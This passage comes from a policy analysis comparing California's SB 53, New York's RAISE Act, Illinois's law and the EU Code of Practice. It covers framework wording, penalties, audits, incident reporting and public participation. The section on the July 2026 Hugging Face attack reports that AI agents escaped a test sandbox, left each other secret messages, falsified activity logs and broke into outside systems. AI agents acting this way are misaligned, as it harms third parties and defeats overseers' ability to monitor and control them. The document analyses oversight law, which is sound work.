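| Wording | What the attorney general must prove |
|---|---|
| We will add a filter before release if the ratio reaches 1.5. | The ratio was at least 1.5 and Alder added no filter. |
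| We will ensure appropriate safeguards if a model gives novices meaningful uplift. | A ratio of 1.6 is meaningful uplift, and the existing safeguards were not appropriate. |
| We will consider further safeguards where warranted. | Further safeguards were warranted, and nobody considered any. |

Under the first wording, Alder's own test report would settle the case. The second would require expert witnesses, and Alder could hire its own. Under the third, the minutes of one meeting might be a complete defence. All three wordings arguably satisfy California's requirement to describe an approach to mitigations.

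Vague wording does not protect a company completely. If Alder's scientists wrote in a memo that 1.6 was obviously meaningful, and the company then announced that its model gave no meaningful uplift, the memo could show that the announcement was misleading and not in good faith.

The attorney general might learn about the memo from an employee. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against "covered employees" who report violations. If an employee proves that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But "covered employees" includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the definition. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

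Companies that have signed the European Code of Practice also need measurable capability tiers for the most serious risks. That gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a reason to write precise thresholds. They could still put those in the document they send to the AI Office and publish a looser version in California.

### What the leading companies changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks in 2025 or early 2026. They made some commitments firmer, loosened others and dropped a few.

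In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most important commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had unilaterally committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version removed that commitment, and Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. The change came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing alone does not show that the law caused it.

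OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for mass political manipulation, from the risks the company tests against formal thresholds. The revision also loosened OpenAI's commitments by adding the clause that lets it take account of competitors' safeguards.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold in September 2025 for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The European Code had made manipulation a compulsory subject that July, which may have influenced Google. OpenAI signed the Code too, so in Europe it has to consider a risk that it had removed from its own list of thresholds.

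Anthropic's new policy was firmer about disclosure, with regular public risk reports and some outside review. Overall, the company moved away from promising when it would stop and towards promising what it would report. American legislators made roughly the same choice, though one company's policy cannot establish a general trend.

Anthropic has also kept its voluntary policy separate from the "Frontier Compliance Framework" that it published for SB 53. The duty to comply applies to the framework that the law requires, so breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not violate that duty, although falsely claiming to have kept the promise could still be illegal.

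### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public dispute over the duty to comply came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was the first release it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, a level in its Preparedness Framework that triggers further safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had omitted some of those safeguards.

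*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the disagreement. The missing safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require them. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when the cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified it.

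Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

If OpenAI's interpretation is right, it used the safety report to explain an existing rule, and it complied. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI either broke its framework or changed it. If it changed the framework, a clarification in one model's safety report would probably not meet the duty to publish and justify a material change.

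OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI applied safeguards for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the new model reached the High threshold in that area, but for autonomy it treated the proxy tests as good enough to leave safeguards out. A framework could specify what to do when a test is inconclusive, but SB 53 does not require this.

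Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. It is uncertain whether a California court would treat a safety framework the same way. If the court did not, a company could benefit from writing its framework unclearly.

The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. There appears to be no public ruling on the disputed wording, so other developers have learned much less from the episode than governments did from the Compliance Committee's findings on legal costs.

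The Midas Project could make the allegation only because OpenAI had promised specific safeguards at a specific level. Cedar's vague phrase "meaningful uplift" would have provided very little basis for a similar allegation.

### Who checks

Supporters of SB 53 believe it makes voluntary promises enforceable. Bailey argues in a report for AEI that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly describe a system in which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies claim.

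The second half of that description is too favorable. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue over a broken framework or a false statement, and the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of internal risks, but the law gives neither a specific power to test a model. The bill once required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped them. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

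Few people have the expertise an auditor needs, and many of them move between companies and government. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it may be to find auditors who know the subject and have no ties to the companies, though they do not discredit the report.

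Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a private market for independent checking does not yet exist, so the government must do it first. Under its proposal, government-approved private firms would gradually take over the work as the market develops. Illinois chose to rely on private auditors from the start. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise.

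The audit could be a substantive check on compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of the bill, it covers every requirement in the framework section, including the duty to follow the framework. The auditor must describe any material deviation, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements to the company's compliance processes. In the report, the auditor must also assess whether the company has appointed senior staff to implement its controls and given them enough authority. The auditor must disclose its methods and the kind of information it examined, and the lead auditor must sign the results. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty.

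If Alder had released its model without the filter, the audit should find this and the published report should describe it. An audit of Birch should find nothing wrong, because Birch kept its promise to act at a ratio of 2. Cedar's auditor would have to decide whether 1.6 was "meaningful uplift", which neither the framework nor the law defines. Auditors usually test a company against a stated standard, so this one might only confirm that Cedar had discussed the result and recorded a decision. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

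State officials may not see everything the auditor finds. The engrossed text requires the company to send them a redacted copy and, on request, to give them access to the report "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. An official who could read only the redacted version would struggle to question the auditor's conclusions.

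A much more searching check took place at Anthropic in 2026, although none of the three state laws required it. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2.

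METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report therefore understated how close the company might be to an important threshold.

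Anthropic's public statement was probably lawful under SB 53. It matched the company's central estimate, and the law does not count faster research by itself as a catastrophic risk. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published an assessment would have found nothing wrong. METR found the problem because it could compare the statement with the evidence behind it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the public could not see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

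Anthropic had more control over an earlier review of a different section of the same report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. The later reviewers had better access and firmer rights, but their readers could verify less for themselves.

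The prediction that officials will judge compliance by checklist fits the wording of the state laws, which require a framework to cover the listed subjects and the company to follow it. There has been little chance to test the prediction, because the framework duties in New York and Illinois have not started and California's officials have apparently not published a judgement on any framework. The best evidence that a check can go deeper than a checklist comes from METR, which is not a regulator and needed Anthropic's permission to see the data.

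### What a violation costs

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level above which the main duties apply. For OpenAI, which put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, it is less than 0.005%.

A company deciding whether to keep a promise would compare the penalty for breaking it with the cost of keeping it. Suppose Alder has revenue of $20 billion, needs four weeks to build its filter and loses $5 million in profit for each day it delays the launch. Keeping its promise would cost $140 million. According to Latham & Watkins, New York's limit for a first violation is also $1 million, and Illinois has the same penalties as New York. The table compares the maximum penalty for a single first violation under different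 rules.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of Alder's revenue | Delay that would cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | 5 hours |
| All three state laws together, from 2028 | $3 million | 0.015% | 14 hours |
| Earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | 0.05% | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 4 months |

If Alder cared only about money and the missing filter counted as one violation in California, it would release the model and pay the penalty. A European fine could change that decision. If Alder expected either the maximum fine or none, and put the chance of the fine above about 23%, waiting would be cheaper.

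SB 53 does not define how to count violations. A court might find one for each model, each missing safeguard or each day. Even if the court counted each day as a violation, Alder could sell the model while it built the filter and owe at most $28 million after four weeks, a fifth of the cost of waiting. The Illinois text sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a company that fails to file its disclosure statement, but no daily penalty for breaking a framework.

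A company caught breaking its own framework risks more than a fine. Steptoe, a law firm, warns that companies could lose goodwill among people who use AI. Brookings suggests that buyers and investors may come to expect safety reports and risk assessments routinely. If Alder lost one contract worth $10 million in profit because it broke its promise, it would lose ten times SB 53's maximum penalty. Employees can also sue if a company illegally punishes them for reporting a danger.

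Liability for deception could be larger still. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court found that Alder had misled 100,000 customers about its safeguards and counted each one as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million, which is more than the delay would have cost. But deception law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a precise statement is easier to prove false.

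Public pressure can work without any finding of a violation. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, the month after the attack, it called for the law to go further. Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thinks stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, and notes that the request could help the company show regulators and investors that it supports safe development. Either motive would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $1 million fine.

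## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 sets a firm deadline for reporting accidents to the state but lists very few reportable events. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, and California's officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

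- **Tampering or theft.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

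The injury requirement excludes some very serious events. If a thief copied the weights of Alder's pathogen model, Alder would not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury. If an agent escaped from Birch and wiped the records of forty companies, causing $900 million in damage, Birch would not have to report a loss of control, because nobody was hurt, or a catastrophe, because the damage was below $1 billion. Birch would have to report only if the agent had also deceived the company in the way the last item describes.

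The whistleblower provisions have a slightly wider definition. In Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a theft of weights also counts if it results in property damage, and the model need not exceed the computing threshold. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not change what a company must report. The extra words may be left over from an earlier draft, since legislators narrowed various definitions to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

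A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

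Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, which leaves a strange gap. The theft of Alder's weights might put thousands of people in imminent danger, but SB 53 would not require a warning until the theft had hurt one of them. Alder should still call the police, and other laws might require it to.

New York's deadline will be much shorter. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office announced that large developers would have to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The reports will presumably go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act.

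### What the public sees

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section, so the public may never see them. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report from a developer, and it may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, it must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information. The law covers so few companies that there might be only one or two incidents in a year, and the office could find it hard to describe them usefully without revealing which companies were involved.

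Under the Aarhus Convention, if an accident at the pig farm threatened the village's water, the authorities would have to warn the people at risk immediately. The incident section of SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the public. California requires companies to reveal data breaches, but as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, it has no comparable rule for a company whose models break out of a test. When the article appeared in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures, but KQED warns that the others' silence did not prove they had none.

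### The attack, clause by clause

According to KQED, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The following week, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

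According to Pho's article for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, outside investigators later found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The table compares the attack with each part of the definition.

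| Kind of incident | What matches | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering or theft | No reported tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models that had evaded their developer's control | Any reported harm near the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Death or bodily injury |
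| Deception | Agents falsified their logs | Depends on how one reads two phrases |

The official conclusion is easy to defend for the first three rows but much less obvious for deception, because that item does not require anyone to be hurt.

One of the two phrases is the exception for evaluations, which covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this seems too generous to OpenAI, which had designed its test to measure hacking. The exception would clearly apply if OpenAI had been testing whether its models would falsify their logs. OpenAI could reply that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a hacking test encourages concealment too, but it had not asked the agents to conceal anything from OpenAI itself.

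The other phrase is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents that coordinate, hide their activity and attack an outsider are fairly good evidence that the risk was higher than people had thought. OpenAI could argue that agents which broke into one company to do well on a test came nowhere near killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, but the clause is about risk. The law also does not specify a baseline for the increase, which could be the developer's last assessment, the risk from its previous model, or the risk the day before.

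A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a sensible aim, since the office could receive more reports than it can handle if companies had to report every model that tried to open a blocked website. But neither this statement nor Snow's explains how the office read the clause on deception. Unlike the Aarhus Compliance Committee's findings, the two statements therefore give others little they can apply to later cases. Anthropic's lawyers, for example, can learn that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, but not which fact would have made it reportable.

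OpenAI may also not have been required to report the attack, because developers only have to report incidents involving frontier models. KQED reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, GPT-4.5 was the only OpenAI model above California's computing threshold. If the models in the attack were below it, SB 53 encouraged OpenAI to report but did not require it to, regardless of what the agents had done. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

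### Whether the vetoed bill would have covered it

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but thought more work was needed. By September, he was saying it had been a mistake to abandon his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time, so he had reasons to want SB 1047 vindicated.

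The wording mostly supports him. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something a user did not request, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The definition does not require death or injury. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but only inside the test, and its controls had clearly failed.

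Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, a dispute similar to the one over deception in SB 53. But that increase in risk would have been the main question for every escape. Under SB 53, an escape that hurts nobody and causes no catastrophe is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer.

A report in late July would probably have changed little, since OpenAI made its own public disclosure within about a week of Hugging Face's announcement. Reports of earlier events might have been more useful. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If OpenAI had been required to report those events, officials could have started asking about its test environment weeks before the agents reached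 Hugging Face.

The state has had to rely largely on voluntary disclosure instead. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised their report but objected that it hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

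Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology does review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers each year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident". Unless legislators amend that definition, as later bills propose to do for other parts of the law, the July attack will remain a precedent for not reporting.

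### California's complaint against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its caption cites two laws, both much older than frontier AI:

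- **Unfair competition** (Business and Professions Code section 17200). This law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- **Public nuisance** (Civil Code section 3494). A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably harms or endangers the community at large. This section lets public officials act to end one.

The caption does not cite SB 53. The nine-paragraph introduction, which sets out the state's case, mentions neither that law nor OpenAI's published safety framework. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also describes only the nuisance and unfair competition claims. SB 53 could still play a role, because an unfair competition claim that a business practice is "unlawful" can rest on a breach of another statute. The state could therefore argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, for example by making misleading statements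 about catastrophic risk.

The first of the complaint's two main arguments is that OpenAI endangered the public. OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, removed protections that it builds into its public products, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint describes similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

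SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. It required OpenAI to report one of those 80 events only if the event injured somebody, caused a catastrophe or met the conditions for deception. Some of the events may have been trivial, but the state could not judge that without details, which Bonta complains OpenAI has refused to provide. In response to subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

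The state's other argument is that OpenAI misled customers and the public. According to the complaint, the company repeatedly assured them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI instead "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The introduction does not specify which policies.

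Bonta wants the court to order an end to the nuisance, force OpenAI to change its practices and impose civil penalties. The first remedy may be hard to define because the attack is over, but Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing remains a threat. OpenAI announced in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). If those changes work, the company could argue that there is no nuisance left to end.

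OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he also describes an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the misbehaviour. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases of agents gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These disclosures might help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but they might also support Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable, since OpenAI had more reason to expect an escape if every lab knew that agents could do it.

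As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any part of the case. The allegations are unproved, and a court could reject both the claim that OpenAI endangered the public and the claim that it misled anyone.

### Whether the law's aim had any legal effect

The third prediction from the Aarhus criticism was that the AI laws' stated aim would have little legal effect. In stating SB 53's aim, the legislators wrote that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks if it is not developed carefully, and they gave "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" and "loss of control" as examples. They also called timely incident reports "essential" for informing public authorities of emerging risks.

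The July attack combined hacking with loss of control, yet the state's emergency office concluded that the reporting duty did not apply. This is good evidence for the prediction. The office could have used the legislators' findings to interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" broadly, much as a lawyer might use the Convention's preamble to strengthen Article 1, but it apparently did not. In the Ukraine case, the Compliance Committee was similarly reluctant to give Article 1 any force of its own. However, the office's view does not bind a court, which might read the clause differently.

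But California used other laws to respond to the danger. The nuisance claim in particular does not depend on whether OpenAI wrote a framework or followed it. If Bonta wins, OpenAI will face an order or a penalty partly because its testing put the public at risk, and other developers will learn something about how securely they must test. Substantive law would then supplement the AI laws more than their text suggests, though still far less than it supplements the Aarhus procedures.

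The nuisance claim is also much easier to bring after an attack than before one. Birch's model raises novices' success at the laboratory task from 25% to 40%, but nobody has used it to make a pathogen. An attorney general who called its release a public nuisance would have to persuade a judge that 40% was too high without being able to cite a victim, an attack or a legal limit. The prediction therefore looks strongest for the slow, invisible risks that safety frameworks are supposed to manage.

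Supporters of transparency laws can read the lawsuit differently, arguing that published promises matter because they provide evidence of deception. Suppose agents escape from both Alder and Cedar one weekend when nobody is watching. Alder had promised in its framework that staff would monitor every test around the clock, while Cedar had promised "appropriate oversight". A prosecutor could compare Alder's promise with its staff rota and have most of what a deception case requires. Against Cedar, the prosecutor would first have to prove that leaving a test unattended for a weekend was inappropriate. On this reading, SB 53 does not need to set a safety standard itself, because it makes companies publish statements that prosecutors can hold them to under older laws.

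The complaint partly supports this reading, since assurances about monitoring and secure testing are central to it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states are in the coalition demanding answers from OpenAI, and their letter also raised consumer-protection law. But OpenAI was publishing safety promises well before SB 53 required it to, and the complaint's introduction does not attribute any of the assurances to a document the law required. Bonta might have been able to bring much the same case without SB 53.

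Evidence at trial could change that assessment, especially OpenAI's regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services about the risk from internal use. If a summary from the spring of 2026 described the test environment as secure when OpenAI's staff already knew that agents were getting out, the state would have a false statement that OpenAI would not have made without SB 53. If the summaries were too vague to contradict what staff knew, they would pose little legal risk to OpenAI.

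## Public consultation and who may challenge a developer

California may be able to use OpenAI's confidential summaries of internal risk in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, but the public has no right to see them. The Aarhus Convention lets someone living near a pig farm request data, comment on the permit and go to court. Frontier AI laws give the public much weaker versions of these rights and rely mainly on attorneys general and employees willing to report their employers.

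### Asking for safety documents

A teacher in San Francisco who wants to know how Birch tested its model on the pathogen task can read the framework and the transparency report on Birch's website. SB 53 requires Birch to give people a way to contact it, but does not require it to reply. By contrast, the pig farm's neighbour is normally entitled to an answer within a month.

The neighbour sends her request to a public authority, so the teacher might likewise ask the state. But the California Legislature exempted incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports from the public-records law. It reasoned that publishing them might endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how agents escaped from a test but a poor reason to withhold how often they escaped, and the exemption covers the whole report.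 Under the Convention, an authority may refuse a request only on a listed ground, and for most grounds it must also consider the public interest.

SB 53 also has no procedure for a reader to contest a company's redactions. New York and Illinois have similar rules. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, an incident report stays exempt from disclosure when the state office passes it to another agency. The Illinois General Assembly exempted auditors' working papers from disclosure, but companies must publish a high-level summary of each audit. Both states will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so people will at least know which companies accept that the law covers them.

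A teacher in Lyon could ask the European Commission for the report that Birch sent to the AI Office. A 2001 regulation lets the Commission withhold documents to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. That is closer to the Convention's approach, though Birch's test protocols would probably stay secret. The Convention covers only environmental information, so the teacher could use it to request data on emissions from a data centre's generators, but probably not the safety results of a model trained there. *Dawn of a new information frontier?* (Whittaker and Weaver, 2025) connects the Convention with AI, but its subject is how AI affects access to environmental information.

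### Being heard before a release

Under the Convention, the authority must hear the pig farm's neighbours while all options are still open. None of the three state laws requires a developer to consult the public before it adopts a framework or releases a model. Birch can publish its transparency report on the day its model goes on sale, so the teacher may first hear of the model that day.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider input from stakeholders when it recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law lists academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies as examples of stakeholders, but not consumer or safety groups.

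Under SB 53, the public has no reserved seats in deciding how dangerous a model may be, but it does have them in planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If the state funds it, a 14-member consortium will design the cluster, with three seats for labour organisations and three for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

The teacher can't turn to her city council either. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois also lets only the state regulate frontier models. New York may offer a better opportunity because its agencies normally have to publish proposed rules and accept comments. People could therefore try to influence what the new state office makes developers disclose.

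### Who influenced the European Code

The main public consultation on frontier AI rules took place while thirteen independent experts were drafting the European Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the first meeting in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They could join four working groups and comment on each draft at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The second draft came out in December, the third in March 2025 and the final text in July. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, count more than 1,000 participants and four rounds of drafting over eleven months.

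Soder and Prović think this approach could be more accessible than Europe's usual standards bodies, where fees can exclude smaller groups. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the body writing technical standards for the AI Act draws its members largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack resources or don't know they can.

However, participants did not have equal access. The Commission invited the companies that the Code would regulate to separate workshops with the experts, saying that the Code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and the investigation's sources said they never received the promised minutes.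 In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials reportedly told them that only minor changes were possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders were far more numerous, but they did not have greater access. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the entire process.

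The best evidence of influence on the text concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that companies had to assess. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical words, that assessing it should be optional, and the third draft made that change. The final Code still requires companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must always consider.

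The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, but not that they persuaded the experts. The experts may have thought that other parts of the AI Act, such as its rules on hiring and credit systems, dealt with discrimination better. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied partly on anonymous insiders and published its findings before the final text came out.

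Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also expressed "grave concern" that early drafts of the code of practice weakened the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

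The Commission had also hired consultants to help with the drafting, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that the consultants had business ties to companies such as Microsoft and Google. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they could have affected what the experts read, but there is no evidence that they distorted it.

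Companies did not get everything they wanted. The final version still requires measurable risk tiers and written justifications, and Meta, which had criticized the second draft as "regulatory overreach", refused to sign it.

The fourth prediction from the Aarhus criticism, that participation favours those with resources, therefore looks mostly right, but money is only part of the explanation. The leading developers could also threaten not to sign the Code, which even a rich charity could not do. The Code is voluntary and would have been worth little if they had refused. One civil society representative told the investigators, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke".

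*Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies a well-known "ladder" of citizen participation to AI. Consultation is on the middle rungs, where people can speak but have no power over the decision, and partnership is higher. Most civil society groups were at the consultation level, while the leading developers were closer to partnership.

Organised groups can have more influence on a legislature. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three advocacy organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, as the sponsors of SB 53. This is some evidence that companies are not the only groups with influence, but it still fits the prediction that a few organisations do most of the participating.

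### Who may sue and who may only complain

If Birch breaks its framework, the teacher cannot seek a penalty in any of the three states. Only the attorney general can.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits over a breach | no express ban | expressly barred | expressly barred |
| Whistleblower section | yes, with a right to sue over retaliation | none | yes, with no separate right to sue |
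| First yearly incident report to legislators | from January 2027 | from January 2028 | by January 2029 |
| Public list of large developers | none | yes | yes |

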